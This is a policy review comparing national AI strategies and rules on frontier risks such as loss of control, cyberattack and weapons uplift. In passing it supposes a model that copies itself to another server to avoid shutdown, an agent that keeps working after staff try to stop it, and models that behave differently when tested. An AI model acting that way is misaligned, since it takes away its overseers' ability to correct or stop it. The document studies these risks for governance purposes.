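The New South Wales text is the most practical. It includes checks on whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. According to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*, all uses of AI in the state government must go through this framework, including agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. However, the framework applies to the state government as a customer, so the developer can sell the same model elsewhere.

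The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) add that humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible". India generally governs the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, so the approval rule concerns what a system does in use and not what a developer may build.

Suppose a developer discovers before release that its new model sometimes copies itself to another server to avoid being switched off. If the developer has signed the EU Code, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable enough to go ahead. The New South Wales rule applies only if a state agency wants to use the model, and the Indian one only when a finished product is about to take a critical action. The Emirati guideline might never apply, since a model that copies itself has not necessarily hurt or deceived anyone. None of the four specifies how often a model may resist shutdown, or how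 capable it must be, before someone must act.

Some of this variety is sensible, because a government department needs an off switch and a developer needs a rule for when to stop. But before states could recognise each other's tests or agree on a common prohibition, they would have to settle what they are measuring, and current national texts provide little basis for doing so.

### How far the results can be trusted

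The percentages describe these 101 documents and can't be generalised to all middle powers, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. Small states such as Estonia and New Zealand are missing. The percentages also depend on how drafters arrange their texts, because a long code with twenty short sections produces more records than a law that puts everything into one section. They show where governments have written a lot, which may not be where they have imposed many requirements.

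Leaving out defence and national security probably affects the findings on weapons and offensive cyber capability most, because security agencies usually handle those subjects. It matters less for loss of control, since a duty to test whether a commercial model can be shut down would normally appear in civilian rules.

The team based its framework partly on the EU AI Act and found that the EU fits it best. They acknowledge this circularity and tried to reduce it by setting a lower bar for systemic risk than European law does and by accepting definitions that cover only generative AI. The results on loss of control are less affected because that definition comes from the Athens Roundtable and the International AI Safety Report. But one of the team's five members works for The Future Society, which published the roundtable's report and helps to lead a campaign for international AI prohibitions.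 That could influence which gaps the paper emphasises, though it doesn't change how many provisions are binding.

A language model helped produce 471 of the 587 records, 98 of them from translated text. Nobody on the team was proficient in Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean, so they translated documents by machine, translated them back to look for discrepancies, and asked experts to settle the important ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found in its own work that language models tend to mark a risk as covered when a document merely contains governance language. Schwab's team guarded against this by having a researcher compare every proposed record with the original. This check is good for removing false matches but less likely to reveal passages the model missed.

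The paper is also a working draft, and its details don't always agree. Taiwan has provisions on evaluation according to one table, but the text lists it among the jurisdictions with none. A Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts is classed as binding law in the findings and as soft law in the reference list. Differences of one or two provisions between jurisdictions therefore mean little. The main result is more reliable, since the general pattern held when the team removed twelve documents that had qualified only by defining generative AI.

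The dataset stops at 30 July 2026. It includes Canada's June 2026 strategy but not later government responses to the July incidents with AI agents. South Korea was already consulting on a further rule for developers of high-performance AI, which may fill part of its gap on incident reporting.

### What the strategies contribute

Strategies mostly add promises by governments about their own conduct. Of the 382 provisions, 56 (about one in seven) are such promises from a strategy or action plan. Singapore's 2023 strategy commits the government to testing frontier models. Canada's 2026 strategy promises to expand its safety institute, and Kenya's 2025 strategy promises to create a channel for reporting incidents. An EU action plan of July 2026 promises to fund testing capacity by 2027. None of these four commitments requires anything of developers.

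India's guidelines, which Schwab and colleagues class as a strategy document, are more specific. They contain one of the four provisions on controllability testing and one of the four wordings of loss of control. They also propose a national database of AI incidents, with no threat of a penalty for reporting, to encourage companies to report. By contrast, a 2025 Emirati white paper defines general-purpose AI but contains no provision in any of the four areas.

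On the four-level scale, the mapping is good at detecting tasks and duties but poor at detecting risks that a strategy only names. Its rules exclude documents that only describe dangers, and even a strategy that qualifies gets a record only for provisions in one of the four areas. A government could therefore write a page about the possibility of losing control of AI without assigning anyone to deal with it, and that page would not appear in the data.

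Chile and Nigeria have both produced national AI plans, yet the only document from either country in the dataset is a bill. The team most likely left the plans out because they neither define general-purpose AI nor give anyone a task concerning its particular risks, although it may have excluded one for being a draft or out of date.

The paper also does not report how many of the 11 provisions on loss of control, or the 11 on CBRN uplift, come from strategies. The team has published its lists of documents, definitions and public bodies, but releases the individual provisions only on request. Until someone counts the provisions from strategies, the only way to find out how a particular strategy treats these dangers is to read it.

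## Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand before and after 2023

These four states are a good group to start with because they publish in English and have similar legal systems. They also share intelligence with one another and the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, so their security agencies probably have similar information about AI. Yet their strategies treat frontier risk very differently. Britain named it as early as 2021. Canada and Australia assigned some work on it to public bodies after 2023. New Zealand published a strategy that omits it, although a draft came close to including it.

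### Canada's "AI for All"

Canada's 2017 strategy was a research programme more than a plan for governing AI. The federal budget provided C$125 million, and CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto, used it to recruit scientists and support institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The stated aim closest to risk was to lead international thinking about the economic, ethical, legal and policy implications of AI. None of the aims concerned weapons, cyberattack or loss of control, so the programme counts as silent on the four-level scale, as was normal more than five years before ChatGPT.

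Its successor, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), subtitled "AI for All", came out on 4 June 2026. It has 50 pages and six pillars. The first, on protecting Canadians and their democracy, deals mainly with deepfakes, disinformation, biased algorithms, unsafe chatbots and the misuse of personal data. The government argues throughout that people will not use AI unless they trust it. It wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and presents safety largely as a way to reach that target.

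Canada's strategy addresses frontier risk most clearly in a promise to work with frontier companies and foreign partners to protect Canadians and critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". It also gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models, but doesn't specify which risks the institute should look for. The strategy provides the same amount for a new programme to help artists use AI, and fourteen times as much in extra support for computing power for small and medium-sized companies.

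The strategy never names loss of control as a danger to Canada. It doesn't contain the terms "catastrophic", "existential", "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", and "nuclear" refers only to electricity. "Control" always concerns personal data, computing infrastructure or foreign ownership. The government's promise to keep a "human in the loop" applies to important decisions in public services.

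Canada's strategy includes a box about LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. LawZero is developing AI to oversee the agents that frontier companies deploy. According to the box, its mission puts Canada at the centre of efforts to ensure that "increasingly capable AI remains aligned with human interests". This implies, without stating it, that AI might not remain aligned, but the strategy doesn't discuss that possibility further. The box is in the pillar on scaling up Canadian companies, next to praise for the language-model company Cohere. The surrounding text suggests that Canadian safety research could become a world-leading product if it succeeds commercially. The pillar on protecting Canadians doesn't mention LawZero.

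"AI for All" counts as tasked for cyberattack on the scale, though this rating is somewhat generous because the promise belongs to the government as a whole and not to a particular body. "National security threats" might also include biological weapons, and officials may well have meant it to, but nobody could hold a minister to that reading. The strategy does not address loss of control, unless the hint about LawZero counts.

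In its AI strategy, the Government of Canada reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It gives the figure in a paragraph about the country's slow adoption of AI, alongside poor results for training and literacy, and concludes that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints". Its main remedy is free training. The poll doesn't show what people fear, and many may be thinking of jobs or fake news, but the strategy doesn't discuss whether any of their fears might be justified.

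Prime Minister Mark Carney's launch speech was no more explicit. In the transcript, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Carney lists deepfakes, unsafe chatbots, disinformation, threats to privacy and dependence on foreign suppliers. He also warns that AI could be "weaponised against us", but the full sentence compares AI with payment systems and supply chains, so the danger is that another government could cut Canada off, rather than frontier risk.

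The strategy also describes Canada as home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies", meaning Cohere, although Schwab and colleagues place it below the frontier. If the government were right, Canada could regulate a frontier developer at home, which most middle powers can't do. The strategy instead proposes to keep such companies in Canada, help them export, buy their products and sometimes take shares in them.

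### What Canadian experts objected to

The day after the launch, the magazine The Walrus published eight mostly critical responses in *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026). Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, objected that the strategy is largely voluntary. It creates no statutory rules for any type of high-risk AI. Companies do not appear to have to comply with the planned certification or watermarking schemes, and the government need not publish the results of its safety investigations. The previous government's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never passed, had many flaws in Attard-Frost's view but contained clear requirements and disclosure rules. Maroussia Lévesque, a researcher at Harvard Law School, thinks Canada learned the wrong lesson from the Act's failure by giving up on comprehensive obligations.

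Several experts criticized the idea that education will produce trust. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian SHIELD Institute, trusts aeroplanes without knowing anything about aviation, because someone regulates them and they go where they should. Danica Pawlick-Potts of York University pointed to the finding that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity, and complained that the government tries to cure dissent rather than understand it. Sheldon Fernandez, a former chief executive of DarwinAI, disputed the strategy's claim that trust does not slow innovation. He argued that it sometimes does, because his company had to accept that AI systems are opaque in order to use them.

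None of the eight experts mentioned loss of control or weapons. They complained about privacy, human rights, Indigenous land, the environment and the power of American technology companies. A magazine chose them within a day of publication, so they are not a representative sample, and two of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, are Canadian. But the responses suggest that the usual critics of AI policy will give a minister little trouble for saying nothing about frontier risk. The legal duties and public reporting those critics want most would still help with frontier risk. If the law required the safety institute to publish its findings, the government would find it harder to ignore a bad result on biological weapons.

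### The United Kingdom's early exception

The UK Government published its *National AI Strategy* on 22 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It was a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower", and most of it covers research, skills, data, computing power and investment. In it, the government also says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring. A non-aligned system has goals that conflict with what people want, so the passage effectively refers to loss of control without using the term.

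The government assigned some work to follow up on the sentence. The Office for AI, a small unit shared by two ministries, would coordinate the assessment of long-term AI safety and risks across government, including whether officials had enough technical expertise. Ministers could use their powers over foreign investment against a few worrying actors, and the centre of government would work with the security services to consider AI, both narrow and more general, as a top-level security issue. The strategy therefore reaches the third level of the scale, "tasked", although the assigned work was mostly to gather information.

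In the United Kingdom's *National AI Strategy*, the section on risk, safety and long-term development starts on page 60, just before the next steps on page 62. A minister or other reader interested in the main policies could easily have stopped before reaching it.

The March 2023 white paper on AI regulation again gave the theme a minor role. It mainly proposed that existing regulators apply five general principles without new legislation. It also proposed a central team to monitor risks that no single regulator covers. Its examples of unlikely but very harmful risks included existential risk from AGI and risks to biosecurity.

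By the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November, officials had largely changed their vocabulary. In a research paper on frontier AI, the UK Government acknowledged the debate about whether and when AGI might arrive, but argued that a model's risks depend on its capabilities and how people use it. A frontier model could therefore be dangerous without matching humans across many tasks, as an AGI would. The paper set out five scenarios for 2030, which differ in factors such as ownership, access, safety measures and geopolitics.

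The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 returned the UK's focus to economic growth. Its 50 recommendations are mainly about computing power, data, talent and wider use of AI, although one is to keep supporting and expanding the government's safety institute. The plan counts as "tasked" only if it is credited with the institute's existing work on weapons and control.

Between its 2021 strategy and its 2025 plan, Britain hosted the first summit on catastrophic AI risk and set up an institute to test frontier models. Comparing only the two documents would therefore give the false impression that it had become less interested in the subject. Once the institute existed, the government could leave catastrophic risk to it when drawing up a growth plan. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation for the companies building the most powerful models, but two years later Schwab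 and colleagues found no binding British duty on developers to evaluate their models.

### Australia's National AI Plan

Australia's AI Action Plan of 2021 had four aims, none of which concerned frontier risk: business adoption, talent, research on national problems, and a reputation for responsible AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan*, which a different government released in December 2025, is also mostly about investment, adoption and skills, but its third goal is to keep Australians safe.

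In its chapter on international cooperation, Australia's plan states that national security agencies are working with partners on emerging threats, "such as the future prospect of AI systems achieving Artificial General Intelligence". Koundouri and colleagues' finding about AGI therefore no longer holds for Australia. The plan doesn't explain why AGI would be a threat. The concern might be loss of control, or it might be that a hostile state develops AGI first.

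Two other passages are more practical. The Department of Home Affairs coordinates a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, the closest any of the four governments' current strategies comes to addressing CBRN uplift. The new AI Safety Institute will study "upstream" risks, which arise from a model's capabilities and training, and "downstream" harms to people who use AI. These terms correspond to the model layer and the application layer. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, by the law firm MinterEllison, puts the institute's budget at just under A$30 million.

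The plan also covers what to do after something has gone wrong, which few national strategies discuss. The government would respond to a major AI incident using its general crisis management framework. So far it has committed only to considering how AI harms fit into that framework, so that every agency knows its role.

This puts Australia at the tasked level, more firmly than Canada, because the plan names AGI and identifies the agencies working on it. AGI is still a small part of the document, and the safety chapter gives more space to deepfakes, "nudify" apps, copyright, medical devices and the rights of First Nations people. Near the end, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists bias, privacy breaches, disinformation and cyber threats as emerging risks. The plan also states in a disclaimer that it does not commit the government to any particular course of action,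 and it leaves the detailed work of defence and intelligence agencies to separate arrangements.

The plan imposes no new duty on model developers. In September 2024 the government had consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, possibly including advanced general-purpose models. The plan's safety chapter instead relies on existing, mostly technology-neutral laws, and the government promises more regulation if necessary. Guidance for businesses remains voluntary, and MinterEllison reports that a simpler set of six practices effectively replaced the earlier safety standard in October 2025.

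Since then the institute's remit has become a little more specific. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *AI safety science* that the institute monitors frontier models, including agents that can pursue goals autonomously. The federal Digital Transformation Agency has also added advice on such agents to its technical standard for government. According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, the agency recognises that the agents create new problems of control and oversight. Like most Australian text on this subject, the advice is for public agencies that use AI, not the companies that develop it.

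### The New South Wales framework

The shutdown check in the New South Wales AI Assessment Framework of 2026 is the most explicit text on loss of control in any of these countries. The framework, which is compulsory for state agencies, grew out of problems with the old assessments, which *Building Trust in Government AI* describes as slow, heavily reliant on experts and sometimes inconsistent between similar projects. The paper is by CSIRO, the national science agency, which helped with the redesign.

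The new version starts with 16 yes-or-no questions about the project, and the answers determine which of 349 more detailed questions the agency has to answer. The framework also lists 32 critical uses, such as health diagnosis. It separates intrinsic risks from design risks. An intrinsic risk comes with the task, whoever or whatever performs it, as when a mistake would be irreversible or the people affected are vulnerable. A design risk comes from choices about the system, such as how much autonomy it has, who hosts it and whether a person can override it.

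Four sets of rules then determine the level of risk. The first identifies projects with high intrinsic risk, and the second looks for bad combinations, such as sensitive data with no way for people to contest a decision. The third catches cases the others have missed, and the fourth adds up a score and checks it against the earlier results. According to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, the agency cannot overrule the outcome by deciding that nothing more is necessary. An independent AI Review Committee examines every high-risk or critical system. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives a fairly modest example of a high-risk system, a chatbot for the public.

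Suppose a housing department wants an AI agent to sort applications for emergency accommodation and book rooms. The applicants are vulnerable and a wrong refusal could leave someone on the street, so the intrinsic risk is high whatever software the department chooses. The department can reduce the design risk by having an official confirm each refusal. If the agent keeps working after staff try to stop it during a trial, the department has a good reason not to use it, but the developer would not have to fix the fault or report it.

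The shutdown check doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. CSIRO lists "Autonomy & Human Override" as a design risk, which better design and controls can reduce. Those measures can provide an off switch, but a model's tendency to resist it probably comes from training, which a state agency can't change. The agency might not detect the tendency either, since some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

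CSIRO reports that the developers tested the framework's logic on more than 2,400 possible uses of AI, including 20 reference cases from real state projects, the EU AI Act and databases of past incidents. The logic consistently identified the high-risk uses. This is good evidence that it sorts familiar projects sensibly, but weak evidence about the shutdown check, because there were few real cases of resistance to test it on.

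New South Wales had already begun to address AI agents in Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025). The guidance warns that when several agents work together, the others may copy one agent's mistake or accept it without question, and it recommends starting with careful, controlled tests. This advice is more useful to an official than a sentence about AGI in a national plan. The state probably issued it because it buys AI systems and would have to deal with the consequences if one misbehaved.

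### New Zealand's strategy and its draft

New Zealand had no AI strategy before 2023. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) published *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled "Investing with confidence", in July 2025. By the strategy's own account, New Zealand was the last OECD country to publish one. The ministry argues that training foundation models often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and favours large economies, so New Zealanders should concentrate on using what others build.

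New Zealand's AI strategy does not address frontier risk. It discusses privacy, security, bias and the protection of Māori knowledge, mostly as worries that hold companies back. Its closest reference to catastrophe is a complaint that media coverage "often emphasises dystopian scenarios", which MBIE lists among the reasons businesses doubt the value of AI. Critics called the strategy "worryingly light" on ethics, according to RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025), while business welcomed it.

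Officials had written something different a few weeks earlier in the New Zealand Government's draft of *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which was later released after an official information request. Its section on protecting a free, open and democratic society warns that AI could help "state, criminal, and terrorist actors to increase their capabilities". It calls AI a standard tool for people who want to cause harm online, because it makes cyberattacks easier and faster. The draft describes the intelligence agencies' job as understanding current and future harms and scanning for threats with foreign partners. It also lists the AI Safety Summit series among the international meetings that matter to New Zealand.

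The published version contains none of this. The draft would probably have counted as tasked for cyberattack, and its remark about terrorists came close to a mention of weapons uplift. It contained nothing on loss of control.

The change shows that someone in government had thought of the danger, so ignorance doesn't explain New Zealand's silence. It doesn't show that ministers ordered the removal or had stopped worrying. The published strategy was reorganised around barriers to private investment, and most of the draft's material on healthcare was also cut. The security section drew on the National Security Strategy, so an editor could reasonably have decided that it didn't belong in a message to business. Even so, companies that read the strategy for the government's view of AI will find fear described as an obstacle and no mention of terrorists.

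### What changed, and in which documents

| Document | Closest wording to frontier risk | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017 | Ethical, legal and policy implications of AI | Silent |
| Canada, 2026 | "cyber and national security threats" | Tasked on cyber, silent on loss of control |
| UK, 2021 | "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" | Tasked |
| UK, 2025 | Support for the safety institute | Borderline tasked |
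| Australia, 2021 | Responsible AI | Silent |
| Australia, 2025 | AGI as an emerging threat; synthetic biology | Tasked |
| New South Wales, 2026 | Whether a system resists shutdown | Tasked, for state agencies |
| New Zealand, 2025 | "dystopian scenarios" in the media | Silent |

Canada and Australia moved up in the table after 2023, mainly because each now had a safety institute to which it could assign work. Under both strategies, the government funds the institute and lets it decide which dangers to study. Each country's level therefore depends heavily on what its institute does, and a change in the institute's priorities could make the assigned work meaningless even if the text of the strategy stayed the same.

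Current national strategies tend to be less specific about frontier risk than other documents. Shutdown resistance appears in a state government's risk assessment, and the most careful British discussion of frontier capabilities is in a research paper. New Zealand's sentence about terrorists remains only in a draft. These documents are written for experts or for a narrow practical purpose, whereas ministers use a national strategy to attract investors and reassure voters.

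None of the four states has imposed a legal duty concerning frontier model risk, and three have stalled or moved away from one. Canada's bill died, Australia put aside its mandatory guardrails, and Britain's promised law for the most powerful models had still not appeared in July 2026. These proposals differed considerably, and only Britain's was mainly about frontier developers. But all three governments were closer to binding rules on general-purpose AI in 2024 than they were when Canada published "AI for All".

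## Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India before and after 2023

Since January 2026, South Korea has had a law that imposes duties on the developers of large AI models, a step that Canada, Australia and Britain put off. Singapore, Japan, Taiwan and India rely mostly on guidance, public research and instructions to government bodies. But the South Korean law names none of the catastrophic risks, while Singapore, which has no binding rules for model developers, wrote about loss of control in its 2023 national strategy.

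### Singapore's strategies

Singapore's first plan, Smart Nation Singapore's 2019 *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, focused on deploying AI. In it, the government launched five national projects, ranging from freight planning to predicting chronic disease. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's foreword mentions cyberattacks and privacy breaches, and the opening chapters add changes to jobs and the governance of decisions made by machines. The passage closest to a concern about control is a warning that people could become less accountable to one another as they automate more. That concern is about institutions rather than a system that resists correction, so these passages rate as "silent" on the four-level scale.

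The Government of Singapore published its *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit. The strategy acknowledges concerns ranging from how well models work to "loss of control and existential risks". This is more direct than Canada's 2026 strategy, which never names loss of control as a danger to the country. But the commitment that follows is cautious. Singapore "remains open to engaging with all perspectives" and will start by making systems reliable and unbiased and by preventing malicious use. The malicious uses it lists are scams, cyberattacks and disinformation, which AI could make larger, faster and more sophisticated. The strategy also describes international discussion of AI safety as largely about reliability, bias and suitable values, which is surprising so soon after a summit on catastrophic risk.

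One of the strategy's fifteen actions is to continue research with partners, "particularly around alignment and evaluations". Alignment research could bear directly on loss of control, but the same chapter calls for models to be aligned with "human and cultural values", so a project on whether a chatbot gives culturally suitable answers would also fit. Schwab and colleagues report that the government has also promised to test frontier models itself, which they regard as the only firm commitment in Singapore's material on testing. Singapore can test a released model as any customer can, but it would need the developer's agreement to test one before release.

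Strategy 2.0 therefore counts as tasked, though loosely. The government names loss of control as a risk and takes on work that could reduce it, but none of the fifteen actions links that work to the risk.

In May 2026 the Government of Singapore updated its AI strategy, and the new document mentions neither loss of control nor catastrophic risk. The government comes closest where it observes that governance has become harder as AI systems have become "more capable and autonomous", and where it calls for safeguards on autonomous systems in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and finance. Yet it is doing more than it was in 2023. It has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities, although the update gives no separate figure for safety. It has published a governance framework for AI agents, which it describes as the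 first from any government. It is also assessing whether Singapore needs a general AI law.

Much of this work concerns AI applications. In the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, for example, companies that use generative or agentic AI have independent firms test their products. By May 2026, the sandbox had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors. A bank can learn whether its customer service agent leaks data, but the tests are not designed to assess whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

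### Why a small state pays for safety research

Singapore's government mostly justifies its safety work by arguing that people will not adopt AI they distrust. According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, told a panel at the AI Action Summit in Paris that Singapore must first understand what people distrust about AI, such as bias and loss of control, and then find fair and rigorous ways to test for those problems. Canada's strategy also links adoption to trust, but its main remedy is to educate the public. Testing is the better response because it can show that the public was right to worry.

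Dependence on foreign companies is another reason. In the OECD database entry *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), Singapore's explanation of its 2023 revision mentions growing concern about AI safety and security, including the difficulty of understanding how language models produce their answers. Singapore also warns that a few companies and countries hold most of the talent and resources, which creates geostrategic and resilience risks. A country in this position has to rely on models it did not build, but it can learn to evaluate them for far less than training a competitor would cost.

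Testing also has commercial value. Strategy 2.0 proposed a domestic testing, inspection and certification industry, and the 2026 update aims to make Singapore a regional hub for it. Safety research has diplomatic value too, since Singapore wants to be a place where rival powers can meet. It works on AI governance with both the United States and China, and hosted the scientists who wrote the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety.

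These reasons probably make the policy more durable, since a government that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can still want the trust, the business and the diplomatic standing. However, they also favour tests that paying customers want. A bank will pay to find out whether its chatbot is reliable, but it has little reason to pay for a study of whether novices can use the underlying model to grow a pathogen.

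### Japan's two plans in seven months

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. *Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026), a Bloomberg survey of government AI strategies, describes the Act as focused on innovation and without strict bans. The Act led to a new kind of national strategy, the AI Basic Plan, which guides policy across the whole government. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025) aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

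Cybersecurity was already a theme of Japanese planning when Singh and colleagues ran their topic model, but the word could refer to ordinary hacking, so the theme shows little about how Japan viewed the most capable models.

The first Basic Plan dealt with safety partly by strengthening the Japan AI Safety Institute. It called for more staff there to dispel public concern about the technology, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reports that an earlier draft would have doubled the staff. The institute was also to carry out technical evaluations, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). This resembles the approach in Australia and Canada, where an institute mostly decides which dangers to address.

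The Japanese government became more specific about AI risk after the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. Crawford and colleagues report that Japan was among several governments that sought access to the model to protect their financial systems. On 19 June the government published a draft revision of the Basic Plan. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the draft highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI, and officials had Mythos in mind. They proposed closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers.

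The Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July. It is still mainly a plan for growth. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) lists adapting to AI agents and strengthening the country's AI capabilities as the first priority. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that the plan also gives the AI Safety Institute a larger role and aims to avoid dependence on particular vendors or countries. The June wording is enough to place Japan at the tasked level for cyberattack. The timing suggests that one model with an obvious effect on banks can change a national plan faster than years of general warnings, though a single case can't establish that.

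### Guidance that companies treat as an order

The scale may understate what the Japanese government can achieve, because it classes guidance as non-binding. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and gave telecommunications as the model case. The government issued guidance there on screening suppliers for national security reasons, and companies knew which supplier it meant although the text named none.

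Japan's 2026 guideline on government use of generative AI shows how such pressure might apply to AI. A ministry that wants to buy a system must complete check sheets that require testing the system and assessing whether it meets the government's conditions. Officials verify the system before putting it into service and again after a major update to the model. The second check is important for frontier risk because a new version can have abilities the old one lacked. If the system fails, the ministry can refuse to buy it, but it cannot make the developer change the model or control the version that private customers use.

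Japanese rules also tend to prescribe precautions instead of forbidding a result. A company that takes the required steps has complied even if the harm occurs. This is reasonable for a familiar hazard with well-tested precautions, but less reassuring for loss of control, because nobody yet knows which precautions would be sufficient.

The "obey" theory depends on one interview, and it probably best fits companies that deal with the same ministry year after year. A Japanese telecommunications operator must consider its next licence. A Californian laboratory that sells worldwide has less to lose, although it might still follow guidance to keep the Japanese government as a customer.

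### Taiwan's classification of risks

Taiwan's AI Action Plan of 2018 was mainly about talent, research and industry. Its most relevant document on frontier risk is the AI Risk Classification Framework of July 2026, which is not a strategy. The framework makes sector authorities responsible for classifying AI risks, including CBRN uplift. That places Taiwan at the tasked level on weapons, with a clearer mandate than the "national security threats" in Canada's strategy.

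Dividing the work by sector helps because a health authority knows more about pathogens than a digital ministry does, but a general-purpose model doesn't belong to one sector. When a laboratory buys software for designing proteins, the health authority can recognise the product and classify its risks. But if a student gets similar help from an ordinary chatbot, the health authority may treat the chatbot as a consumer product that another agency should handle, and the agency for consumer products may have nobody who understands biology.

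Other Taiwanese rules would do little to close this gap. The only relevant definition Schwab and colleagues found describes generative AI by what it produces, so it doesn't single out the most capable models. They also found no duty to report serious AI incidents, so an authority could classify a risk as grave and still never learn that an incident had occurred.

### India's shift from uses to human control

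India's 2018 national AI strategy, by the government think-tank NITI Aayog, focused on healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport. This emphasis has lasted. Prime Minister Narendra Modi hopes AI will create millions of jobs for young people, according to Crawford and colleagues, and farmers can already ask a government-backed chatbot about payments, soil and fertiliser.

India's AI Governance Guidelines come much closer to addressing frontier risk. The government published them in November 2025, three months before it hosted an AI summit in New Delhi. Their two provisions on loss of control, human approval for critical autonomous actions and controllability testing, are more useful together than either would be alone. If an AI agent managing an electricity network proposes to cut off a district to prevent a wider failure, the approval rule requires an engineer to confirm the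 action first. That protects people only if the agent waits for an answer and stops when the engineer refuses, which controllability testing can check.

Neither measure covers the danger that a model helps someone make weapons. A model can explain how to make a nerve agent without acting autonomously, and the person able to switch it off may be the one asking. For loss of control, the guidelines are borderline "tasked" on the scale. They address both regulators and industry, but they are advisory, and Schwab and colleagues found that India's AI safety institute has no enforcement powers.

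India has gone further on cyberattacks, mainly by extending rules it already had. CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, requires organisations to report certain incidents within six hours, and its newer guidelines add AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws to the list. A committee on AI in finance has proposed red-teaming and independent audits, but its recommendations are not yet rules. Schwab and colleagues found five Indian provisions on reporting serious incidents, more than in any other jurisdiction outside the EU.

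None of the five rules applies to the company that built the model. If criminals used a frontier model to break into an Indian hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack to CERT-In. Even if the developer had noticed the criminals preparing the attack weeks earlier, these rules would not require it to tell anyone in India.

### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea's 2019 strategy aimed to improve people's happiness and quality of life and to respond to social change, including in the job market, according to Ethos' *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), an article from Singapore's civil service college. The science ministry has since told Crawford and colleagues that joining the United States and China as one of three AI superpowers is a "core national policy goal". The government more than tripled its AI budget for 2026, to 9.9 trillion won (about US$6.7 billion),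 and plans a special law to speed up data centre construction.

This government has also adopted one of the world's few binding laws on AI developers, the Framework Act, also known in English as the AI Basic Act. Officials present it as part of the same policy, because it contains only "the minimum necessary obligations" and gives companies room to innovate. A threshold based on computation fits that approach, since it reserves some duties for very large models and spares most start-ups.

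The Act applies to "AI business operators", including companies that develop AI and companies that offer it to others. A system can come within scope by meeting a threshold for training computation, set by the Act and its Enforcement Decree, by government designation, or because of how people use it. Companies must then assess and manage risk, and Article 30 also covers testing by the developer. Schwab and colleagues count five binding provisions on risk assessment in South Korea, the most in their sample. The EU has only one, although many of its detailed requirements are in a voluntary code.

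The South Korean law names risks including harm to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but it does not mention loss of control, CBRN uplift or any other catastrophic danger. The named categories are broad enough to cover some frontier risks in practice. An official could argue that help with a pathogen threatens public health, or that an AI-enabled cyberattack threatens infrastructure. Loss of control is harder to fit in, because a model that evades its developer's attempts to shut it down has not necessarily damaged anyone's health, rights or savings. By the time it does, it is too late to assess the model before release.

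The Act also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. South Korea's only such provision is in voluntary guidelines that ask financial companies to tell the supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could escalate into a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. Covering incidents that may occur is valuable because most reporting rules apply only after harm has been done.

Foreign companies currently develop the most capable models, so strict duties on them place little burden on South Korean industry. If South Korea became a third AI superpower, as its government hopes, it would no longer be a middle power in the sense used here. Its regulators would gain direct authority over a frontier developer, but they would also have to enforce the law against a company that the government had spent trillions of won to support.

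### Naming the risk and binding the developer

| Document | Closest wording or measure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2019 | Cyberattacks, privacy, machine decisions | Silent |
| Singapore, 2023 | "loss of control and existential risks" | Tasked, loosely |
| Singapore, 2026 | Safety research and testing | Borderline tasked |
| Japan, 2025 | Technical evaluations by the safety institute | Borderline tasked |
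| Japan, June 2026 draft | Cyberattacks that exploit AI | Tasked on cyberattack |
| Taiwan, 2026 | CBRN uplift among the risks to classify | Tasked on weapons |
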